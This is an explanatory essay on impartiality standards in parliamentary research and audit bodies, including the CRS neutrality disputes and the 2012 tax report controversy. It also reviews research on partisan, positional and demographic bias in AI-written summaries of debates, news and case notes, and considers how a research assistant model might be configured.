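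The most distinctive audit rule gives the audited body a right of reply. According to GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors should obtain and report the responsible officials' views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations. If the officials comment in writing, the report should include a copy or summary of their comments. If the auditors disagree with the comments, they should explain why in the report. If the comments are valid and supported by evidence, the auditors should change the report. If the body does not comment, the auditors may still publish the report and note the lack of comment.

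Suppose the bill has become law, and auditors find that a third of applicants waited more than a month for the free card. The elections agency replies that a printer broke down and that the delays have ended. The auditors check the latest figures. If these confirm the agency's account, the report should make clear that the problem was temporary. If the delays have continued, the report should still include the agency's reply, along with the auditors' reasons for rejecting it.

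International rules require less public disclosure than US rules. INTOSAI's *GUID 3920* (2025), a guide to performance audits, quotes the binding requirements. Auditors must let the audited body comment before publication, and must record in their working papers how they examined the comments and why they rejected any. INTOSAI recommends including the body's views in the published report but does not require it. Readers outside the US may therefore never learn of a disagreement that they could have seen and judged in a US report.

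INTOSAI also requires reports to be balanced. Under its guidance, auditors should include good points as well as bad ones, suppress no facts and avoid exaggerating minor faults. They should present different interpretations of the evidence where people can legitimately hold them. The word "legitimately" means that auditors need not treat an interpretation as a serious alternative if the evidence rules it out.

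Under the US rule, when officials comment only orally, auditors write a summary of the comments and ask the officials to verify it. This can reveal errors that a comparison of texts would miss, because the speakers know what they meant. A research service could do the same with a campaign group whose position it has reduced to one line. It would have to offer this to both sides, since a briefing that only the bill's sponsor had checked would probably lean towards the sponsor. Some speakers will object to a summary that is accurate but unflattering, so the author must keep the final decision.

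### The rules as checks

Most of these rules have one part that a person or program can check and another that depends on judgement, and the table lists the two parts separately. The first nine rows come from the House of Commons Library's techniques, the tenth from the CRS conventions and the last from the GAO's rules.

| Rule | Check on the text | Judgement the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use unemotive wording | Search for loaded words outside quotations, such as "rampant" | Whether an ordinary word has become one side's slogan |
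| Be useful to all sides | Look for the provisions and arguments that each side relies on | What members will need in the debate |
| Give reasonable weight to different views | Confirm that the government and the leading opposition parties both appear, and flag large gaps in length | How strong, relevant and widely held each view is |
| Attribute and quote accurately | Find a named speaker for every claim about the bill's effects, and match each quotation to its source word for word | Whether a paraphrase is fair and a quotation typical of the speaker |
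| Use a range of reputable evidence | Count the sources, open each reference and look for interest groups | Whether the sources are reliable and independent of one another |
| Separate fact from opinion | Trace each statement of fact to a document that supports it | How to treat predictions and sentences that mix the two |
| Take care with conclusions | List the evidence for each conclusion | Whether the evidence is strong enough, and whether to conclude at all |
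| Take care with statistics | Match each figure to its source, and look for the dates, the units and the numbers behind any percentage | Whether the comparison is a fair one |
| Have a colleague review the work | Look for a record of the review and of the changes that followed | Whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots |
| Describe what the bill does and how it changes current law | Match each statement to a section of the bill or the existing law, and compare the version label with the latest text | Which provisions are significant, and how to read ambiguous ones |
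| Publish the audited body's response | Look for the response and for the auditors' reasons if they disagree | Whether the response is valid |

Some checks in the middle column are harder than others. A program can compare a quotation with its source without understanding either. A person or a grader model has to read the text to find every claim about the bill's effects and decide what counts as a claim, so there will be some mistakes. Checking for peer review requires a record from the institution, because the briefing doesn't show whether it was reviewed.

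The checks are also better at finding bad text than at confirming good text. The bad summary of the voter identification bill fails most of them, but a more careful writer could pass them all and still help one side by quoting selectively.

### Why reasonable weight is not an equal number of words

"Reasonable weight" is the vaguest rule in the table, and a developer might be tempted to replace it with a number. The obvious candidate is to give each side the same number of words, which a program can count in an instant. Here is a pair of sentences that passes:

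> Supporters say the bill would stop people from voting under another person's name. Opponents say the bill is a plot to steal the election from them.

The pair sets the supporters' main argument against one of the opponents' weakest, even though each sentence has 13 words and the attribution could be accurate, since some opponent may well have said such a thing. A fairer sentence for the opponents would be "Opponents say some eligible voters lack identification, would not get the free card in time and could not return within three days." It has 22 words, because the objection makes sense only if the reader knows about the card and the provisional ballot. The fairer pair therefore fails the test of equal length that the original pair passes.

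Equal space can also mislead when the two sides disagree about a fact. Suppose a supporter says, without a source, that thousands of people vote under someone else's name at each election. The police figure is seven. That may well be too low, but it has a source, and a briefing that presented the two numbers as equally reliable would create a false balance. An opponent's unsourced prediction that millions would lose their vote calls for the same caution. The House of Commons Library warns against giving views that depart from established positions equal weight just to appear balanced. On climate change, for example, it says staff should acknowledge the politicians who reject the scientific evidence, but not give their view undue prominence.

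Other parts of the dispute are about values, and evidence cannot settle those. One person may think it worse to count a fraudulent vote than to turn away an honest voter, and another may think the reverse. For such disagreements, the Library suggests setting out the different views, if possible in the words of the people who hold them. Giving these views roughly equal space is a sensible starting point, but one speech can contain both a claim about how common fraud is and a claim about how much it matters, and counting words does not separate the two.

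A word count also requires someone to decide how many sides there are. Suppose the sponsor defends the bill and three groups criticise it. A disability charity says some people cannot travel to an election office, a civil liberties group objects to identity cards in principle, and an association of election officials thinks three days is too short. The critics would get 75 per cent of the words if all four had equal space, but 50 per cent if the two sides did. If the officials support the rest of the bill, it is also unclear which side their words belong to.

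Word counts are still useful for spotting possible bias. A reviewer who sees 200 words for the sponsor and ten for the opposition should find out why. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as the opposition party not having published its position yet.

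## Whether an impartial analyst may reach a conclusion

Institutions disagree about whether a researcher who has given every argument about the voter identification bill reasonable weight may tell members that the evidence favours one side. Neutrality means taking no position in a dispute, so a neutral researcher would set out both sides without drawing a conclusion. Objectivity means following the evidence, even to a conclusion that one side dislikes. An institution that promises both will eventually have to choose between them. The House of Commons Library lets its staff draw conclusions that strong evidence supports, but managers and analysts at the CRS have argued about this since at least 2004.

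### From description to recommendation

Analysts can go beyond description by degrees. The table shows four steps, using the invented bill.

| Step | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Reports the bill's contents, the data and each side's claims | "Police recorded nine, four and seven cases at the last three elections. A supporter says the true number is in the thousands." |
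| Appraise | Judges how good the evidence for each claim is | "The police count misses cases that nobody reported. The supporter has given no source for the higher number." |
| Conclude | States what the evidence shows, or what the bill would probably do | "No available evidence shows that impersonation is common, so the bill would probably prevent few cases." |
| Recommend | States what the legislature ought to do | "Congress should reject the bill." |

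Evidence can support or undermine the first three examples, but a recommendation also needs a view about what matters. A member could accept that the bill would prevent few fraudulent votes and still vote for it because she thinks even one is too many. Much of the argument at the CRS is about whether analysts may reach conclusions, and it becomes confused when people treat a conclusion as a recommendation.

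### Mulhollan and Fisher in 2004

Officials at the CRS's predecessor had a similar argument in 1945. Its director, Ernest Griffith, told a congressional hearing that the specialists he wanted to hire would not give advice. Luther Evans of the Library of Congress disagreed and compared their work to a physician's diagnosis. Griffith then accepted that a specialist could state an opinion and give reasons for it. The following year Congress passed a law calling for "analysis, appraisal, and evaluation" of bills without partisan bias.

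This history comes from *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (Fisher, 2019), a statement to a House committee by Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist who spent 36 years at the CRS. Fisher was also a main figure in the later dispute. In 2003 he published a journal article that criticised both the Bush administration and Congress over the decision to go to war in Iraq. After a newspaper column drew attention to the article, a legal adviser to CRS director Daniel Mulhollan told Fisher that he had violated the policy of "neutrality". Fisher answered that he had never come across the word as CRS policy in 33 years there.

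In a statement to staff on 23 January 2004, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, Mulhollan warned against "even the appearance that we have our own agenda as an agency". He wrote that an analyst with a reputation for supporting one position could make the other side suspicious of the CRS.

There is a good case for Mulhollan's view. Most members cannot check an analyst's statistics or case law, so they rely on the reputation of whoever wrote the memo. A supporter of the Iraq war might reasonably doubt even a flawless memo on war powers if its writer had publicly criticised that war. If enough members stop trusting a research service, they can also close it. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the GAO lost a quarter of its budget in the same decade. In *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality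 continues at the Congressional Research Service* (R Street Institute, 2018), Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst who disagrees with the neutrality policy, cites these cuts as a reason for managers' fears.

Fisher replied to Mulhollan on 31 January. He agreed that the work must be nonpartisan, but argued that an emphasis on "neutrality, balance, and even-handedness" left little room for expert analysis, and that Congress would go elsewhere if it received only background material.

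Fisher's best example dates from 1992. The GAO had estimated that a presidential power to veto single items in spending bills could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. A senator asked Fisher to check the estimate, and Fisher, using the same data, put the savings at $2–3 billion at most. The head of the GAO then conceded that the savings could have been "close to zero" and expressed regret for the misleading impression. A neutral memo would have reported that the GAO estimated $70 billion and that others thought this too high. A member who averaged the two estimates would have arrived at about $36 billion, more than ten times Fisher's figure.

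At a 1985 hearing, a Republican suggested that Fisher had written his testimony to please the Democratic chairman. Fisher replied that the result would have been the same if the Republican had asked for it. This is a reasonable standard, since an impartial conclusion may hurt one side but must not depend on who asked for it.

But Fisher's career also shows why a manager might worry. He testified eleven times against item veto proposals and helped a senator pass a law he supported against presidents withholding funds. CRS managers approved the veto testimony at the time, but it went beyond appraising evidence. He described himself as committed to defending the legislature's powers, and a member who wanted a stronger presidency might not have seen him as impartial.

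Mulhollan's statement was mainly about analysts' reputations. A rule that let analysts reach conclusions in their reports but kept them out of public campaigns might have met most of his concern and some of Fisher's. The actual policy seems to have gone further. According to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a June 2026 First Branch Forecast newsletter, Kosar recalls that reaching conclusions became "verboten" and that, for a time, managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion".

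Enforcement was uneven. In January 2006 a CRS memo concluded that Congress was unlikely to have authorized the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme. A committee chairman was furious, but colleagues considered the memo exemplary and nobody disciplined its authors. Richard Grimmett, a former analyst, described this in a court declaration reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*. He argued that there is no fully neutral way to address a contested issue. The article also raises the objection that Congress may not want independent criticism on divisive subjects. If so, analysts who reach conclusions more often will be more useful to some members but less safe in their jobs.

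### The tax report of 2012

In September 2012, weeks before a presidential election in which tax was a central issue, the CRS economist Hungerford (2012), in *Taxes and the Economy*, examined whether cuts in the top US tax rates since 1945 had gone with faster growth. The top rate on ordinary income had fallen from above 90% in the 1950s to 35%. Hungerford related each year's growth in income per person to the change in how much of an extra dollar the top taxpayers could keep. In simplified form, his equation was

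growthₜ = a + b × Δ(1 − MTRₜ) + c × Δ(1 − KTRₜ) + other factors + error.

MTR is the top rate on ordinary income, KTR is the top rate on capital gains, and Δ is the change from the year before. If tax cuts went with faster growth, b and c would be positive. The estimate for b was −0.099, with a standard error of 0.103. Neither this estimate nor the one for c was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hungerford also found no significant link between the top rates and saving, investment or productivity. He did find that lower top rates went with a larger share of income for the richest families.

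He worded the finding on growth in two ways. His summary reported no conclusive evidence of a clear relationship, but his closing remarks went further and said the top rates seemed to have "little or no relation" to the size of the economy. An analyst who is entitled to reach a conclusion may still word it too strongly, and the estimates here support the cautious version better. With that standard error, the usual 95% range for b runs from about −0.30 to +0.10. A cut of ten percentage points in the top rate could therefore have coincided with growth three points lower that year or one point higher, and even one point is a large effect.

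Aides to the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, complained to the CRS about the report's wording and method, according to *Nonpartisan Tax Report Withdrawn After G.O.P. Protest* (Weisman, 2012). They objected to "Bush tax cuts" and "tax cuts for the rich" as politically loaded. They also argued that Hungerford had looked for effects too soon after each tax change and ignored other influences, such as the Federal Reserve's interest rates. On 28 September the CRS withdrew the report, against the advice of its economics division. McConnell's spokesman said the CRS had made this decision itself. Sander Levin, a senior House Democrat, wrote to the CRS's director that he was "deeply disturbed" by what he saw as surrender to political pressure, according to KUNC's *Nonpartisan Research Service Pulls Tax Report After GOP Complaints* (2012).

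Weisman also reported that Hungerford had given at least $5,000 to Democratic campaigns in that election cycle. Mulhollan feared that this sort of fact would make the CRS suspect, though it has no bearing on whether Hungerford's equations were right.

The critics had some serious economic arguments. From 1945 to 1963, a top rate of about 90% began at an income of roughly $200,000, and taxpayers with incomes of $200,000 or more earned only about 1% of all reported income. Between 2005 and 2010, those who paid the top rate earned 13–18% of reported income. The Joint Economic Committee Republicans' *Historical Tax Rates* (2012) argued from these figures that the old rates had little effect because they applied to little income, and that a new increase would do more harm.

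The CRS reissued the report in December. In the new version, Hungerford used the terms "Bush-era tax cuts" and "high-income taxpayers" and explained that correlation does not show causation. He also reported further checks that allowed for delays of three and five years and for monetary policy. The main estimates and the conclusion on growth did not change. He added that the finding was not surprising, because changes in the top rates affect few taxpayers. This is close to the Republicans' explanation of the past, although they drew a different lesson for the future.

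Clark (2012), in *CRS Works on Its Word Choice*, reported a CRS spokeswoman's statement that the service aims for objective analysis that does not advocate a course of action, and that this includes word choice and balanced tone. Clark also reported that many Democrats in Congress said the reissued CRS study vindicated their position in the budget talks. House Ways and Means Committee Democrats (2012) used it to press Republican leaders over taxes. But Entin, in *CRS Study on Tax Rates and Growth Still Flunks the Test*, gave the new version an F. He objected that Congress often changes several taxes at once, and that new equipment and buildings can take five to ten years to appear after a tax cut, so an analysis based on annual changes would miss most of the benefit.

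The revision suggests that complaints about tone and complaints about a conclusion need different remedies. Changing "the rich" to "high-income taxpayers" took no substance from the report, but removing the conclusion would have deprived members of the main result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Comments on the “Withdrawal” of a CRS Report* argued that the CRS should have left the report in place, revised it where the critics were right and explained where they were wrong. Auditors already handle comments from the bodies they audit in much the same way.

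### The 2018 letter and false balance

In a letter of 12 January 2018, current and former analysts complained that the CRS seemed to avoid conclusions on some controversial subjects. They wrote that on these subjects it acted as "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions" and did little to evaluate their credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Does CRS Need to "Recalibrate Its Objectivity"?* (2018) summarized their point as a distinction between being objective and refusing to express a conclusion.

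A briefing can create false balance by giving two claims the same space and the same verb. For example, it might set an unsourced claim of thousands of fraudulent votes beside the police figure of seven. Every sentence may be accurate, but the equal treatment suggests that both claims deserve the same trust.

Climate change was the letter's main example. Alexandra Wyatt, a CRS attorney who signed the letter, told E&E News that her colleagues did a good job of dismissing the argument that humans are not the main cause of warming. But she thought they were too timid about the size of the risks, and that describing those risks vaguely or euphemistically could bias the debate towards inaction. Checking that a briefing quotes both sides would not detect this bias, because the problem is how weakly the briefing states a well-supported finding.

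In reply, a CRS spokesman distinguished expert judgements about a policy's likely consequences from advocacy for it, and said the CRS does not advocate. The letter's signers wanted such judgements, so the two sides' stated positions did not differ much. Their dispute was about what managers would approve. In 2019 the president of the CRS staff union testified that authors scaled back ambitious work because they feared how managers would react, and that reviewers told some of them to cover only what others had said. These accounts come from people in conflict with management, so they are better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it was.

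Reaching conclusions more often has risks. The GAO's $70 billion estimate was a conclusion too, and the agency's reputation made the mistake more persuasive. Analysts can also be selective about when they conclude. Suppose an analyst states plainly that the evidence contradicts the Republicans when it does, but writes "views differ" when it contradicts the Democrats. Each conclusion may be correct, but the work as a whole still favours the Democrats. A rule of strict neutrality prevents this but creates false balance. A remedy with fewer drawbacks is to set the same standard of evidence for both sides and have reviewers compare reports across subjects.

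### Competing quotations in British briefings

UK parliamentary briefings have drawn a similar complaint. In *Submission to the Modernisation Committee's Inquiry* (2024), Xinmei Sun, a doctoral researcher developing a way to assess the impartiality of the Commons Library's briefings, told a House of Commons committee that people at Westminster usually assume impartiality and seldom define it. When they describe it, they often list what it is not. Sun thinks research staff rely too heavily on quotations from opposing sides because they lack a clear line between evidence-based judgement and advice, and that this can turn attention from the issue to the clash between parties.

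A briefing on the voter identification bill could quote a supporter who calls its opponents soft on fraud and an opponent who calls the bill an attack on democracy. The reader would learn that the parties are angry with each other, but not how many voters lack identification or how long a free card takes to arrive.

Quotation has advantages, however. A member about to speak in a debate needs to know what the other side will argue, preferably in its own words, and a researcher with an hour to finish can more easily quote accurately than appraise a disputed study. Sun gives no figures on how often briefings rely too much on quotations, and cites research from 2017 for the claim that MPs would benefit from more appraisal. The criticism is still plausible, because the Library's techniques cover quoting in much more detail than deciding that one claim is better supported.

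### Where three US agencies stand

The CRS does not recommend policies. In *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery*, Jaroscak (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that the agency "takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy". Its analysts can still draw conclusions about what a policy would do. Some CRS reports, such as Hungerford's, include such conclusions, while others apparently only describe the subject when it is controversial.

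The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, routinely reaches conclusions but does not make policy recommendations. It could hardly do its job if it reported only that one side expects a cost of $30 million and the other $300 million. Fisher pointed out that the CBO publishes its best judgement knowing that some members will dislike it. Members do sometimes retaliate. In 2017, some who objected to its estimate for a health bill proposed giving its work to private think tanks. The CBO can defend its estimates by applying the same published methods to bills from either party, a defence that a CRS analyst may lack.

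The GAO goes furthest, because it recommends changes, mostly addressed to the agencies that run programmes. It usually accepts the law's aim. If Congress has promised voters a free identity card, the GAO can recommend that an agency buy a second card printer without deciding whether anyone should need a card to vote. A recommendation about means can therefore be less political than a conclusion about whether a contested bill would work. This makes the four steps only a rough guide to how controversial a sentence will be.

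### Choosing a point for an assistant

The CRS's director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration at a June 2026 hearing on AI that the service's work would be nonpartisan, objective and authoritative. Developers would need more guidance than those words to build an assistant. One developer might build an assistant that only lists each side's claims with sources, while another might build one that also says which claim the evidence supports and how strongly. Both could argue that they had followed the CRS's values, and graders given only the criterion "is objective and nonpartisan" would have to choose between the two assistants by their own preferences.

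Past CRS reports do not settle whether an impartial analyst may reach a conclusion either. First Branch Forecast notes that Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, has mentioned an interest in having the CRS develop its own language models with congressional data. If the critics are right that analysts censored themselves, a model fine-tuned on two decades of CRS reports would probably learn to avoid conclusions on the subjects where analysts avoided them, even though nobody had decided that it should.

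Whoever trains or configures the assistant must therefore decide, based on whom it serves, how far it should go in drawing conclusions and making recommendations. Ministry officials regularly recommend options to ministers in private, so an assistant that refused to would be of little use to them. An auditor's assistant can recommend ways to run a programme but should not judge its aims. In a research service, the assistant might sensibly appraise the evidence in every draft, mark any conclusion for a named analyst to accept or remove, and never make recommendations. Fisher could defend his estimate in person, but a model cannot answer for its conclusion before a committee, and it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of drafts.

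An assistant that may only describe claims, not assess them, would wrongly give an unsourced claim the same standing as a documented one whenever the two conflicted. Its instructions should therefore state how much evidence a conclusion needs, and require the same amount regardless of which party the conclusion would embarrass.

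## How machine-written summaries become one-sided

Applying one standard of evidence to both parties helps only if the draft also gives a fair account of the bill or debate behind it. A model can favour a side without writing a false sentence, through selection (what it includes), order, wording, and attribution (whom it credits with a statement). The invented voter identification bill offers an example of each.

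"The bill would require voters to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person" is true. But a summary that stopped there would leave out the free card and the provisional ballot, and the bill would look harsher than it is. This is a fault of selection, which coverage measures:

coverage = important items in the summary ÷ important items in the source.

If all four provisions count as important, the one-sentence summary has 25% coverage. But a single figure can hide partiality. Suppose each side in a debate makes five important arguments. A summary with six of the ten has 60% coverage, whether it includes three from each side or five from the supporters and one from the opponents. A reviewer therefore has to calculate coverage for each side separately.

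The order of arguments in a summary matters because one side gets the last word. For example, "Opponents say some voters would not get a card in time, but the card would be free" favours the sponsor, and swapping the two halves would favour the opponents.

A summary can present the same rule as a restriction or a concession. "The bill would stop voters without identification from casting an ordinary ballot" is as accurate as "The bill would let voters without identification cast a provisional ballot," but it sounds much worse.

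A correct attribution can still mislead. Opponents do say what this sentence reports: "Opponents say voters without identification would have to show it at an election office within three days." But provision 3 contains this requirement, so attributing it to opponents makes it look like a complaint when it is a fact.

### Speakers missing from debate summaries

The most detailed evidence from a legislature comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which tested whether models represent every speaker in a European Parliament debate equally well. The study used 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The researchers chose old debates because they wanted to compare summaries of the original speeches with summaries of the official English versions, and the Parliament later stopped translating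 its transcripts.

Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and the smaller Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarized both versions of every debate using four methods, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

Ordinary scores compare a whole summary with a whole debate, so they can miss errors about who said what. The researchers demonstrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 and one that omitted Ringo's scored 0.71, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

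They therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, read only the summary and extracted everything attributed to a given speaker. The researchers then used BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the speech. In the doughnut debate, the summary with swapped opinions now scored 0.50 and the one without Ringo 0.51, both below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate in 96% of their verdicts.

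The score combines recall (R) and precision (P) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Recall is the share of the speech that the reconstruction captures, so it works like coverage for one speaker. Precision is the share of the reconstruction that the speech supports, and it falls if the summary credits a speaker with views they did not express.

Speaking order had a large effect when a model summarized the whole transcript in one step. The Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected. To measure the pattern, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores:

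ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

Here μ is a speaker's expected score, and x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the last speech. For Claude Sonnet 4, β₀ was −0.174, β₁ was −4.410 and β₂ was 3.311. With these values, the expected score is about 0.46 at the start, 0.16 two-thirds of the way through and 0.22 at the end.

Suppose the minister and the main opposition speaker open the debate on the voter identification bill, and government members who oppose the bill speak an hour later. A summary that gives more weight to early speakers would report the two official positions and leave out the split in the governing party.

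Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern. Hierarchical summarization worked better. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, including its issue, position, arguments and proposals. In the one-level version, the model then combined these notes into a debate summary. In the two-level version, it first wrote four summaries, one each for the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all speeches, and then combined those.

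The two-level version flattened the curve for every model, partly by lowering the first speakers' scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients imply that the score two-thirds of the way through rose from 0.16 to 0.25, while the score at the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. The one-level version was less reliable. According to the regression results, it made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers even more.

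Hierarchical summarization did little to help speakers of languages other than English. The Claude models represented them less faithfully than English speakers under almost every method, even when given the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that some content may have been lost before it reached the models, because the Parliament translates some languages through a third one. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, since the software that compares texts across languages is weaker for less common languages.

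The procedure did not remove differences between parties either. After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre groups more fully than the rest. Phi-4 showed a similar lean, but only with hierarchical summarization. When it summarized in one step, it left out so many speakers that no difference between parties was visible. The gap was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries omitted more of what the other groups said but did not distort it more.

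The party result is less certain than the one on speaking order. The equation for it includes only party and speaking order, but party groups also differ in the languages their members speak. A group with many Polish or Hungarian members could score badly because of language, whatever its politics.

Equal scores for all speakers also don't quite match what a research service needs. If the twentieth speaker only repeats the second, a good summary may leave out the twentieth, but this measure would penalize the omission.

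### Combining sources with different leanings

Staff often have to combine several sources in one briefing. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) studied this task with 742 news articles about 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families.

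In one test, the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then estimated what share of each summary leaned left, centre or right. The researchers expected each share to be about one third in an unbiased summary. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model in each family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

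| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

The centre share was too low for all 13 models, ranging from 4% to 22%, and the right share was always above a third. Gemma 3 leaned furthest right on average, and Qwen2.5 had the largest left shares.

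Larger models were not reliably fairer. The smallest Gemma came closest of all 13 models to an even split, while the largest had the highest right share. Llama's shares barely changed between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The largest Qwen had the highest centre share of any model, but also leaned further right than the smaller ones. Medium-sized models generally did best on a broader set of five fairness measures. A parliament therefore cannot assume that a larger model will produce fairer summaries.

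The shares depend on the classifier as well as on the summaries. It has no category for text without a political leaning, so even "Polling stations close at 8 p.m." has to count as left, centre or right. The benchmark of one third is also doubtful, because it comes from ratings of the publishers and not from running the classifier on their articles. If the classifier recognized only a fifth of centrist text as centrist and never mistook partisan text for it, it would give a perfectly balanced summary a centre share of about 7%, which is close to what several of the models got.

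The publisher ratings are crude too, since a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral account of a bill. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say human checks would help show how much the classifier's errors affect the results. The differences between models are probably more reliable than each model's distance from one third, because the same classifier scored them all.

Unlike in the European Parliament, it made no significant difference here which leaning came first. One possible reason is that each set of articles had fewer than 5,000 words, and a model may lose track of the middle only in longer texts.

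Other studies have found a lean to the left. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) used 20,344 articles on five contested US issues, including abortion and immigration, and found that several well-known models favoured the Democrats. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote "neutral" summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. For all four models, the better summaries were closer to left-leaning than to right-leaning coverage of the same events, though DeepSeek was the most balanced. These studies used different models, articles and measures, so together they do not support a general claim that summaries lean left or right.

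Summarizing can also remove slant. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected three web browsers' summaries of 13,777 US news articles. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning articles received less slanted summaries, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries.

However, the browsers toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to Republicans. In Microsoft Edge, whose summaries come from Copilot, the figures were 53% and 24%. Xia and colleagues caution that the gap may simply reflect differences in how the articles express praise and hostility.

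A debate summary has to report how strongly each speaker supported or opposed a bill, though a less slanted summary may suit someone reading the news. Softening only one party's speeches would misrepresent the debate.

### Changing one detail about a person

Differences between summaries of different articles or speeches may come from the sources rather than the model. Researchers can rule this out by comparing summaries of texts that are identical except for one detail. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with case notes on older people receiving care in London.

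Social workers had written the notes between 2010 and 2020 to describe what help each person needed. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a second version of each note with only the person's gender changed. Rickman then excluded pairs whose versions differed in number of sentences or words, and notes that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, which left 617 pairs. Two models from 2024, Gemma and Llama 3, and two from 2019, BART and T5, summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

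The two sets of notes described identical needs, so the summaries should have used health terms about equally often for women and men. The table shows how often they used these terms for each.

| Model | Physical health terms: women | Physical health terms: men | Mental health terms: women | Mental health terms: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
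| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. It used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It also described men's needs more directly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man went to hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

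Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences, mostly in what they included. In one case, BART added that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out of the man's summary.

Checking for false statements would have caught almost none of this. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original notes, and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma mostly left out women's problems or described them vaguely, and did not invent problems for men. A council official who read only the summaries might still conclude that the men needed more help.

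The notes were at most 500 words long, the models are now old, and the comparison was by gender rather than political party. But a bill summary could go wrong in the same way. If a model wrote "a three-day deadline" under one party's name and "arrangements for voters without identification" under the other's, both phrases would be accurate, but the second would hide the main objection to the clause.

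A similar experiment is closer to the work of ministries. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, collected 9,438 comments that US agencies had invited on two proposed environmental rules. They removed near-duplicates, which made up almost three-quarters of the comments, and used 182 of the rest. They added an opening sentence with a name and an occupation, either financial analyst or street vendor. The names suggested different genders and racial groups. Eight models wrote more than 106,000 summaries of these comments.

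Only the commenter's occupation made a consistent difference. When the commenter was a street vendor, the summaries kept slightly less of the original meaning (about 1% less similarity to the comment) and used slightly simpler language (a reading level 0.7 school grades lower). Gender had no detectable effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes changed almost nothing.

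An official would probably not notice a difference of this size in a single summary. Across thousands of comments, though, it could make the arguments of people in low-status jobs slightly less visible. Kim and colleagues gave the models only a one-sentence instruction, and they note that the systems agencies use may behave differently.

### Whether a sponsor's party changes a bill summary

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether a model summarizes a bill differently depending on its sponsor's party. A researcher would have to run a label-swap test by giving a model the same bill, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one, and comparing the summaries.

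The nearest evidence comes from a simpler task, labelling political statements as positive, negative or neutral. *LLMs as annotators*, by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, found that naming a party affected the labels models chose. A sponsor's party might affect a bill's summary in the same way, but the effect could be much weaker because a bill gives the model far more text than a single statement does.

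Not all tests of bill summaries check for partiality. In *Thomson* (2026), a grader model scores summaries of 3,269 federal and 1,237 Californian bills for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content, but not for neutrality. Leaving out the free card makes the bill look worse and leaving out the three-day deadline makes it look better, but a summary with either omission could get the same mark for completeness.

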